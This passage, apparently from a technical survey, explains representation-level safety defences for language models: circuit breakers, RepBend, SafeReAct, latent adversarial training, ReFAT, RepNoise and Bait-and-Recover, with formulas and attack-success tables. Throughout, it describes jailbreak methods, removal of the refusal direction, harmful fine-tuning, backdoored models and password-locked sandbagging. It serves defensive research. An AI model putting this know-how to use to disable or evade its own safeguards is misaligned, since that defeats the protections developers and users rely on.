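The harmful set contains requests and answers that an uncensored model wrote on a wide range of subjects. Zou and colleagues discarded any that closely resembled their test requests. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless.

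Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer might activate its refusal states, which training would then damage. For this model, Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers without the requests that led to them, and put examples of refusals in the retain set. Leaving out the added answers raised the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 5.8%. Leaving out the refusals lowered it to 0.6%, but also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, from 8.0 to 7.7.

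Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other has low-rank adapters in its first 21 layers, and only the adapters change. Both copies read the same texts, and the method compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text, the loss is

L_harm = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The frozen copy gives h and the trained copy gives h′. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the frozen activation is (3, 4), the loss changes as follows:

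| Trained copy | h·h′ | ‖h‖ ‖h′‖ | Cosine | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), before training | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | 25 | −1 | 0 |

Moving the vector from (3, 4) to (4, 3) barely lowers the loss, because the direction is nearly the same. At (−4, 3) the vector is perpendicular to the original and the loss is zero. The ReLU keeps the loss at zero beyond that point, so training doesn't push the vector further towards (−3, −4). That opposite vector would be a poor target anyway, because it carries the same information with its sign reversed.

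For the retain set, the loss is the plain distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

If the activation for an ordinary request changes from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), this loss is 0.5. Unlike the cosine, the distance also reflects changes in the activation's length.

The two losses have changing weights. At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harm + α(t/2T) L_retain

The first version of the paper printed these weights the other way round. For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weight on breaking the harmful states fell from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on undoing the side effects rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. With the example activations (4, 3) and (1, 2.5), the halfway loss would be 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

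Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, but it did not converge on Llama-3. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) offers a likely reason: RMU's loss fails to converge when the activations are already longer than the target, which makes it less effective in middle and late layers. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss converged and let through fewer attacks than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but the MT-Bench score was lower (7.1 against 7.5). Rerouting's cosine loss is therefore better mainly because it needs less tuning and does less damage to the model.

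### What happens when the breaker trips

A rerouted model doesn't necessarily refuse. Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening of an answer about making an illegal drug and compared its activations with those of the original model. At layer 5, which the training did not target, the activations stayed similar. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity dropped sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words. In another test, on Mistral, they disguised the name of the drug, and the model began a harmful answer and then lapsed into meaningless text.

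Broken text is a worse response for a user than a refusal with a reason. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when the circuit breaker has activated, then stopping the output and showing a proper message. The change is easy to detect, partly because the activation vectors often become much longer, although the loss does not require this.

### The 2024 results

The main test used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate as a percentage.

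| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting | Mistral-7B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Optimised string of characters (GCG) | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Attacker supplies the opening words | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Optimised input vectors | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Steering away from refusal | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
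| Average of all ten settings | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

MT-Bench scores hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama and from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral. Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral-based model adversarially trained against GCG. It resisted GCG better than the rerouted model did, with 7.8% of attempts succeeding, but 46.9% succeeded when the attacker supplied the opening words of the response, and the average across attacks was 31.7%. These results fit the argument for circuit breakers, that a defence trained against one attack does poorly on others, while one trained without any attacks does fairly well on all of them.

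The results were striking in 2024, but later researchers have defeated circuit breakers with stronger attacks. The protection was uneven even in the original test, where nearly a quarter of the rewritten requests still worked on Mistral.

Zou and colleagues also tested how well rerouting carries over between kinds of harm, which bears on whether harmful answers share an internal state. They split the harmful set into six subjects, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Rerouting worked well on the subject used in training. But a Llama model trained only on cybercrime let through 80.1% of misinformation attacks, and one trained only on chemical and biological harms let through 73.3%. Training on a broad "harmful" category carried over much better, letting through between 1.6% and 20.6% of attacks. Mistral also generalised better than Llama, letting through at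 most 41.4%. So the method generalises across attacks more reliably than across kinds of harm, and a developer who leaves a subject out of the harmful set cannot count on protection there.

A defence can also detect harmful states without disabling them. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a token. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused ordinary requests as often as rerouting did. Across five attack settings on Llama, the better probe let through an average of 6.8% of attacks, compared with 3.1% for rerouting and 32.6% for the undefended model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking internal states throughout the answer. But the attacks did not target the probes, and an attacker who knew about them might have succeeded more often.

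The same paper extends rerouting to images and software agents. In the image test, the attacker altered a picture's pixels to make LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B comply with harmful requests. The original model complied with 91.0% of 133 requests. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers did not help (96.2%), while rerouting reduced the rate to 14.3%. Rerouting changed scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding by at most half a point.

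To test agents, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests that would require a harmful function call, such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3 complied with 58% of them, or 82% when the tester forced the reply to begin with the name of the function. With rerouting, these rates fell to 8% and 14%, and the score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0. All these tests used single requests, so they don't show how well rerouting works when an attacker pursues a goal over a long conversation.

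Zou and colleagues also reported results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines rerouting with other representation-level training. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it scored higher than the original model on MT-Bench.

### RepBend

Rerouting specifies which state the model should leave but not where it should go. RepBend, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, adds a destination. Its loss has four terms:

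L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β cos_sim(A_u) + γ KL(M | M′)

The vector v_s is the difference between the trained and original activations on safe text, which includes harmful requests with safe answers. Keeping v_s short preserves good behaviour. The vector v_u is the same difference on harmful requests with harmful answers. Its term in the loss has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the trained activations move away from the original ones.

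The third term is the average cosine between the trained model's activations for different harmful requests. Raising it makes the model represent these requests similarly, which should lead to a consistent kind of refusal instead of random text. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on safe text, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, β was 0.1 and γ was 0.3.

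Suppose the original activation for a harmful answer is again (3, 4). Moving to (−4, 3) gives v_u = (−7, −1), with a length of about 7.07. If v_s has length 0.5, the average cosine is 0.9 and the KL divergence is 0.1, then

L = 0.25 − 3.54 − 0.09 + 0.03 = −3.35

The push away from harmful states dominates. Unlike rerouting, RepBend can lower its loss by changing an activation's length without changing its direction. If an activation doubles from (3, 4) to (6, 8), it has moved a distance of 5, so RepBend's loss falls, but rerouting would still give it the maximum loss because its direction is unchanged. Rerouting's loss also stops falling once the vectors are at right angles, while RepBend's second term can keep falling indefinitely. The other terms and the limited number of training steps have to hold it back, which may be why Yousefpour and colleagues found the method sometimes sensitive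 to the weights on its loss terms.

RepBend also works on different layers. It preserves safe activations at every layer but pushes harmful ones away only at layer 20 and later, where the researchers found the largest gains.

Yousefpour and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on eight sets of attacks. They tested both the published circuit-breaker models and versions they trained on their own data. The next table gives average attack success rates as percentages.

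| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Circuit breakers, published | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| RepBend | 3.2 | 3.1 |

On Llama, RepBend's gain over the retrained circuit breakers comes entirely from attacks that use the model's internals. Ordinary text attacks succeeded about equally often against the retrained circuit breakers (2.9%) and RepBend (3.0%). The largest gap was on optimised input vectors, which succeeded 41.7% of the time against the retrained circuit breakers and 3.3% against RepBend. NPO, which trains on outputs alone, had the lowest success rate for text attacks on both models, at about 1%, but on Llama 51.7% of the attacks on input vectors succeeded against it. This supports the case for changing internal states, at least when the attacker has the weights.

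The comparison probably favours RepBend somewhat, because Yousefpour and colleagues searched over its training length, layers and loss weights but don't describe an equally wide search for the other methods. Input-vector attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on one circuit-breaker version of Mistral and 55.8% on the other, so data and settings evidently matter as well as the loss.

Retraining only slightly reduced ordinary performance on Mistral and Llama, whose average scores over eight capability benchmarks fell by 1.5 and 1.2 points respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, harmful compliance on one test dropped from 28.7% to 1.3%, but the share of harmless, tricky-looking prompts that it answered also fell, from 98.8% to 82.8%.

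The third term did not eliminate broken text. When the researchers forced a RepBend model to begin a deceptive email, it continued with random, low-probability tokens.

### Reactivating safety that later training has hidden

Circuit breakers and RepBend move a model away from a state known to be bad, whereas a 2026 method moves it towards a known good state found inside the model.

Specialised training often weakens safety. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in reasoning models. One model, a version of Qwen-7B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 45% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

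They suspected that the reasoning training had masked the model's safety mechanisms without removing them. As a first test, they added safety reminders or examples of refusals to the prompt. Harmful answers became less common, but so did correct answers to mathematics problems.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers scored each neuron's importance by multiplying the size of its weights by the size of its typical inputs. They then removed the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning problems but not in the top 30% for safety data. Harmful answers became much rarer, while removing a random 20% of neurons had no such effect. The damaged model might give fewer harmful answers because it can no longer write competent ones, but the result of the random removal makes this explanation less likely.

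Their defence, SafeReAct, uses the cut-down model as a teacher. For each harmful prompt, the teacher also reads a reminder not to produce harmful content, and the full model learns to match its activations:

L_align = the sum over selected layers of ‖h_trained(prompt) − h_teacher(prompt + reminder)‖

A retain loss penalises changes to the activations on reasoning problems, and the weights of the two losses follow the same schedule as in circuit breakers. The training target is a set of activations, so nobody has to write safe answers for the model to imitate. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers on JailbreakBench and the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

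| Reasoning model | Original | Circuit breakers | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33 / 88 | 2 / 85 | 0 / 87 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 45 / 92 | 47 / 92 | 1 / 91 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 / 93 | 41 / 85 | 0 / 91 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 23 / 94 | 17 / 86 | 0 / 94 |

Circuit breakers clearly helped only the Llama model. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-based models write in a style unlike the harmful answers in the circuit-breaker data, so the training missed the internal states behind these models' own harmful answers. If so, rerouting depends on the choice of examples even more than the experiment with six subjects suggested, because the examples have to match the model's own writing style as well as the kind of harm.

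SafeReAct also worked on two reasoning models with 32 billion weights and on a medical model, where harmful answers fell from 66% to 6% and the score on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. The near-zero rates of harmful answers on the two main tests, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, may be optimistic, because the researchers chose how many neurons to cut by checking the teacher's safety on JailbreakBench and built their safety data from AdvBench. Both tests also consist of harmful requests, which are easier to refuse than attacks optimised against the defended model.

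### Removed or only blocked?

Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. Training may instead leave the ability in place and block only the usual way of reaching it.

Evidence is mixed on whether RMU removes knowledge or only hides it. Li, Pan and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of their retrained models, and the probes answered the hazardous questions only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the knowledge was removed, or at least stored in a form that a simple probe cannot read. But *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from 2024, attributes about 71% of one model's performance drop on the biology questions and 45% of its drop on the security questions to noise that covers the knowledge. The rest appears to be a deeper change. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also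 found recoverable knowledge after RMU and some, but not all, of the other unlearning methods it tested. In a comment on the 2024 note, one of RMU's developers wondered whether "circuit breaking" would be a better description than unlearning.

The clearest evidence for rerouting comes from an artificial case. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) examines models that hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. On an ordinary locked model, a technique that edits activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After the researchers rerouted the activations that occur without the password, the same technique recovered nothing, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The skill was still intact, since the model's accuracy with the password stayed within 0.04 of its original level and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary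 lock.

This experiment shows that rerouting can block an ability very firmly without removing it. But the training deliberately avoided rerouting the states that occur with the password, so the experiment doesn't rule out that rerouting can sometimes remove an ability. A circuit breaker trained on every kind of harmful answer might do more damage to the ability itself.

A network can retain an ability that no longer shows in its output. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(s + b), where s is a useful signal and b is a bias. With s = 2 and b = 0, the output is 2. If training lowers b to −3, the output is zero, though s is still 2. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small network, where restoring one bias partly exposed a suppressed feature. The same repair did not work in other versions of the network, and the study leaves open whether large language models behave similarly.

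SafeReAct offers indirect evidence that harmful abilities may survive this retraining. If training a model to reason only masked its safety mechanisms, then 150 steps of circuit-breaker training may well only mask its harmful abilities. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a RepBend model can relearn harmful content when fine-tuned on unsafe data.

An attacker's options depend on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can apply the defence after a customer's fine-tuning, and its users can't remove an adapter. Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU for this arrangement and acknowledge that it does not prevent relearning in a model whose weights are public. An attacker who has the weights can alter the activations or continue the training, so the defence has to withstand both.

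## Training against disturbances to activations and weights

Circuit breakers and similar methods disable the internal states that their examples of harmful text produce, but an attack may produce other harmful states. Another group of defences therefore attacks the model during training. Each step searches for the small change to the model's activations or weights that does the most damage, then trains the model to behave well despite it. A model that withstands the worst disturbance of a given size also withstands every other disturbance of that size, including any that a future jailbreak might cause.

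### Why disturb activations instead of prompts

Adversarial training for language models usually searches for attacks in text. R2D2, for example, repeatedly runs GCG and trains the model to refuse requests containing the strings GCG finds. This search is slow because tokens are discrete, so an attack can't be refined by changing a word slightly. Activations are continuous, so their gradients directly give the small change that would do the most harm.

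Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give a further reason. The number of possible prompts is enormous, but the model represents them with a much smaller set of concepts. A failure that is hard to trigger with text may therefore be easy to trigger by changing the activations. Casper and colleagues use these changes as a substitute for inputs that the developer did not think of, not as a defence against attackers who can edit activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also describes the advantage of not needing an example of the input that triggers the failure.

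The argument covers only disturbances up to the chosen size, and a jailbreak may move the activations further. The search may also miss the worst disturbance. Some of the disturbed states cannot arise from any prompt, so the training may sacrifice ordinary performance to fix problems that would never occur.

### The min-max problem

Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the model at some layer. The earlier layers, f, turn a prompt x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn the activations into an answer. With y as the desired answer and θ as the model's weights, training solves

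min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The inner step chooses the disturbance δ, with norm at most ε, that maximizes the loss L. The outer step changes the weights to reduce that loss, summed over the training examples.

Suppose a harmful request has the activation h = (2, 1), and the model refuses whenever the score w·h is above zero. The vector w = (0, 1) is the only part of the model being trained. The limit ε is 1.5, and the loss is the negative of the score.

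| Stage | w | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disturbance | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1, refused |
| Inner step | (0, 1) | (2, −0.5) | −0.5, answered |
| Outer step | (1, 0.75) | (2, −0.5) | 1.625, refused |
| Next inner step | (1, 0.75) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.875, refused |

The inner step lowers the score fastest by moving against w, so δ = (0, −1.5). The outer step takes a gradient step of size 0.5, which adds half of the disturbed activation to w, giving (0, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −0.5) = (1, 0.75). The model now uses both numbers instead of only the second, and even the worst disturbance in a new search leaves the score above zero.

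No formula gives the worst δ in a real network, so the inner step searches for it by moving δ along the gradient several times, shortening δ whenever it exceeds the limit. Each move needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, and these passes account for most of the computation.

Casper and colleagues found that LAT gave an image classifier better combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on the images, including robustness against 18 attack methods not used in training. For text, they planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and tried to remove them without using the triggers. On one dataset LAT did better than disturbing the input vectors, on another it did worse, and in some runs it strengthened the backdoors. They also found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and had no principled way to choose ε. They did not test jailbreaks.

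### Aiming the disturbance at a harmful answer

A disturbance that merely makes the right answer less likely may produce nonsense instead of harm. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the inner step a target, a specific harmful answer ỹ:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The inner step disturbs the model's activations to make the harmful answer as likely as possible, and the outer step trains the model to refuse anyway. In the experiments, the inner step disturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's token positions.

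On Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also disturbed the input vectors and the four layers (latent adversarial training, or LAT). When the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, 48.8% of attacks succeeded against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after refusal training with LAT. For GCG attacks, the figures were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with LAT, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. The attack success rates are probably too high for all the models, because many of the attacks that the automatic judge counted as successful looked harmless when the researchers read them.

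LAT needed nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training. R2D2, run on Llama-2-7B, needed 6,558 times as many. The gap between R2D2 and LAT was smaller in processor time, where R2D2 took about 36 times as many hours.

The target also seems to help with backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had backdoored and tried to repair them without knowing the triggers. A reward model scored the safety of the answers. With the trigger present, one model scored −6.95 before the repair, −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with LAT. DPO alone made another model's backdoor slightly worse, while LAT improved all five. These backdoors led to ordinary harmful text, which the defender could target. The backdoors that Casper and colleagues planted produced nonsense strings, which a defender could not have predicted from their training data. Targeted LAT may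 therefore work when the defender can guess the hidden behaviour, even without knowing the trigger.

### Removing the refusal direction as the inner step

The inner step of adversarial training doesn't have to search for a disturbance if most jailbreaks damage the same part of the model's internal state. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argue that jailbreaks work mainly by weakening the refusal direction. They measured how four types of attack shifted the activations of harmful requests in three models, and found that the average shift pointed largely away from refusal. When they restored the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

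Their method, ReFAT, removes this component from harmful requests during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. In an earlier example, the average harmful activation was (4, 2, 2). If the refusal direction is the first axis, ReFAT turns this into (0, 2, 2). The third number still marks harmful content, so the model can learn to base its refusal on that. For a harmful request with refusal y, the loss is

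L = −p log P(y | H − R) − (1 − p) log P(y | H)

Here H stands for the activations, R for the part that lies along the refusal direction, and p for the share of examples from which ReFAT removes that part. A further term trains the model to answer harmless requests. Because the refusal direction changes with the weights, Yu and colleagues recalculated it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs with nothing removed from its activations.

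The next table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates (%), and the last shows the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MMLU | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 1 + 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 64.4 | 2,566 + 6 |
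| Disturbed input vectors | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 65.0 | 11 + 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 11 + 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 | 1.5 + 1 |

ReFAT's total of 2.5 passes is about a ninth of LAT's and a thousandth of R2D2's. Its protection against text attacks is roughly as good as LAT's, better against PAIR and worse against GCG. Its large lead in the third column is less surprising, because ReFAT trains the model on exactly that disturbance. The comparison with LAT is rough, because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained and released the LAT model using different data.

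It is less certain that removing the refusal direction comes close to the worst disturbance. Yu and colleagues compared refusal directions with 99 random directions of the same length, and those from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all the random ones. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters, so this test is easy to pass. A comparison with the disturbances that LAT finds would have been more informative. Some GCG attacks got past ReFAT by getting the model to switch to another language or slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, so it probably represented refusal less well in these contexts.

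### Making the training cheaper in 2026

LAT has become cheaper in two ways since 2024: each training step needs less computing, and the training needs fewer examples.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for each step of adversarial training. In the outer step, they train only a small low-rank correction to the frozen model's activations, of the same form as SafeInt's. In the inner step, they search for the disturbance on a copy of the model with a quarter of the MLP neurons removed, then apply it to the full model. They keep the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the loss.

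The choice of which neurons to remove matters a great deal. On a small model, GCG succeeded 33% of the time after training with this copy, compared with 26% when the search used the full model. When He and colleagues removed a random quarter of the neurons instead, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, because disturbances that worked on the copy no longer worked on the full model. The correction also has to cover more than the last token. Applying it to the last 20 tokens reduced GCG's success rate to 26%, but applying it to the last token alone left the rate at 61%, because attention carries the effect of a disturbance from earlier positions.

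On average, the combined method trained 0.0118% of the parameters and used 29.6% less compute per step than LAT, but it gave weaker protection. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 2% with LAT and 15% with the combined method. The models tested were text classifiers, which sort film reviews or detect spam, so the results don't show how well the method would protect a chatbot.

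Latent personality alignment (LPA) replaces the thousands of harmful requests used in LAT with 66 short statements about character, most of them from a public collection of personality tests. In *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), the model learns to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with statements that express malice or flattery, while the inner step pushes its activations towards the wrong answer. No statement mentions a specific harm, but the researchers expected a model with a stable, considerate character to refuse harmful requests.

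This worked well on Llama-3-8B. GCG's success rate fell from 27% to zero, as it did with LAT. The GSM8K score fell only from 75.4% to 73.7%, whereas LAT lowered it to 45.8%. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for LAT. On six sets of harmful requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The normal version lowered the success rate of one automatic jailbreak from 26% to 6%, but reversing the statements, so that the model learned to agree with the bad ones, raised it to 38%. The effect therefore depends on the content of the statements as well as the training procedure. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. LAT lowered it to zero, but the model then answered only 13% of harmless requests.

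Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, later trained Qwen3-8B mainly on undesirable statements such as "I insult people". After 30 training steps, attack success was close to zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak, including two that optimised their prompts against the defended model. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

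Part of this protection may come from a general reluctance to comply, since the right answer to every undesirable statement is "I do not agree with this statement". The model's refusal rate on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard rose from 53% to 66%, which is a drawback, though still far below the 99% of a model trained with LAT. Le and colleagues had found a much smaller advantage over LAT on the same test, with refusal rates of 97.3% for LPA and 99.6% for LAT. The two studies used different models and training settings, so a developer would have to measure over-refusal again for each new model.

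### Defences for models with public weights

LAT disturbs only the activations, but an attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune them. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) define resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs to make the model harmful. A defence has to raise this number above what the attacker can run. It also has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, work against harmful data that the defender has not seen, and let others fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

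Tamper-resistant training applies the min-max idea to the weights. Its inner step simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, and its outer step adjusts the original weights so that the model remains safe afterwards. In outline, it solves

min over θ of [ L_safe(A(θ)) + L_retain(θ) ]

where A(θ) is the set of weights after the simulated attack. The first loss measures how unsafe those weights are, and the second measures the damage to ordinary performance before any attack. Suppose two versions of a model both have a harmfulness score of 0.05, but after 100 steps of simulated fine-tuning one scores 0.7 and the other 0.2. Ordinary safety training can't tell them apart, whereas tamper-resistant training favours the second. Tamirisa and colleagues published a method of this kind for large language models in 2025. The main drawback is cost, since each outer step has to run a small training process of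 its own. Rosati and colleagues considered earlier methods based on simulated training too expensive for large language models.

Their own method, representation noising or RepNoise, doesn't simulate the attack. It tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. The loss has three parts:

L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, which should stay low. L_harmful is the same loss on harmful text, and the minus sign makes training raise it. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. RepNoise measures this distance at every layer, whereas RMU works on one layer.

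Rosati and colleagues add the noise term because raising the loss on harmful text may change mainly the last few layers, which fine-tuning can quickly reverse. Their argument uses a result from information theory. If X is the input, Z the activations and Y the output, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the activations reveal nothing about the harmful text, the output can't depend on it either. However, this holds only for the weights as published, and an attacker's training changes the layers that produce Z. The inequality therefore explains why the method might slow an attacker down, but it can't guarantee that the information won't return.

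In the main tests, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, and extra refusal training beforehand gave no protection. With RepNoise, the score never exceeded 0.13. The defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did, and its MMLU score fell by one point. The defence depended on changes to the early layers. When the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed during defence training, the score after one attack was 0.73 instead of 0.08.

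The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) classes RepNoise as a defence that eliminates harmful representations, which overstates the evidence. RepNoise resisted fine-tuning on five kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence data, but those examples came from the same dataset as the defence data. Fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset could break the defence, as could higher learning rates and more data. RepNoise also had no effect on jailbreaks, so a developer would need another defence against them.

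LAT also makes it somewhat harder for models to relearn removed knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues used several methods, including RMU, to remove hazardous knowledge, then trained the models up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, which is still a large recovery from so little data.

### Protecting the refusal signal

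Instead of fine-tuning, some attackers who have a model's weights measure its refusal direction and edit the weights to suppress it, which takes only minutes. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) protects against this by making the direction hard to measure.

The method adds a small adapter, called the bait, to one layer and a recovery adapter to the next. Suppose harmful requests score 4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones score 1. The bait might lower the harmful score to 1.5, so the difference measured at that layer is 0.5 instead of 3. The recovery adapter then restores the missing 2.5, and the rest of the model works almost as before. The bait also writes a signal along another direction, which helps the recovery adapter target its correction. During training, the two adapters receive separate updates because the recovery loss would otherwise remove the bait. The method repeats this across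 many of the middle and later layers and merges all the adapters into the published weights.

In the main test, an automated tool tried 200 edits on each of four models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The researchers recorded the lowest refusal rate among the edits that left ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The defence raised this rate from an average of 16.25% of harmful requests to 71.75%, and from 3% to 82% on the largest model. General knowledge scores stayed within about 0.2 points, although the smallest model lost 3.9 points on a test of following instructions. The defence can also make a model slightly easier to attack. When the researchers allowed only even smaller changes to ordinary behaviour, the tool's best edit left Qwen3-4B refusing 78% of requests with the defence, compared with 97% without it.

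*Bait-and-Recover* protects the measurement but not the refusal itself. The tests used the tool's default method for estimating the direction, and another method might estimate it better. The researchers do not claim that *Bait-and-Recover* stops fine-tuning.

Another approach is to make refusal depend on more than one direction from the start. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that refusal often lies close to a single direction because the refusals in the training data nearly all begin the same way, for example with "I'm sorry". Every harmful request then pushes the activations towards the same first word. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is 1 when all the examples lie along one direction and grows as they spread out. For the first words themselves, it has a simple form:

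stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first word)

If every refusal starts with the same word, the stable rank is 1. If half do, it is 2, and if there are four equally common openings, it is 4.

To test the idea, Labunets trained versions of a model with 1 billion weights to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each refused about 60% of the questions. More varied openings spread the refusal signal over more directions, and removing the main direction then reduced refusal less. A developer could easily apply this by rewording the refusals in the training data. But the experiment used one small model and an attack on a single direction, and Labunets thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

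## Suppressing the heads and pathways that carry harmful content

Spreading refusal over several directions makes it harder for an attacker to remove. Harmful content may also be spread over many parts of a model, in which case suppressing one part leaves others that can still carry it. Some defences therefore trace harmful content across several layers and act on it at each one. Others look for the few attention heads that a particular jailbreak depends on and weaken them.

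### Why silencing one component may not be enough

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts, found that whole attention layers, not just backup heads, can compensate for damage to one another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of various sizes and families compensate imperfectly for the loss of single heads. These findings make it plausible that jailbreaks could get around suppressed heads in this way, but neither study looked at harmful content, so they don't show that jailbreaks do.

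Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *JPU*. They examined a model whose harmful knowledge other researchers had tried to erase through training, and compared the neurons that mattered most for plain harmful requests with those that mattered most for successful jailbreaks. The two sets hardly overlapped in the intermediate layers, so the jailbreaks relied mainly on neurons that the erasure had missed. Towards the final layers, the jailbreaks' pathways increasingly converged with those of plain harmful requests.

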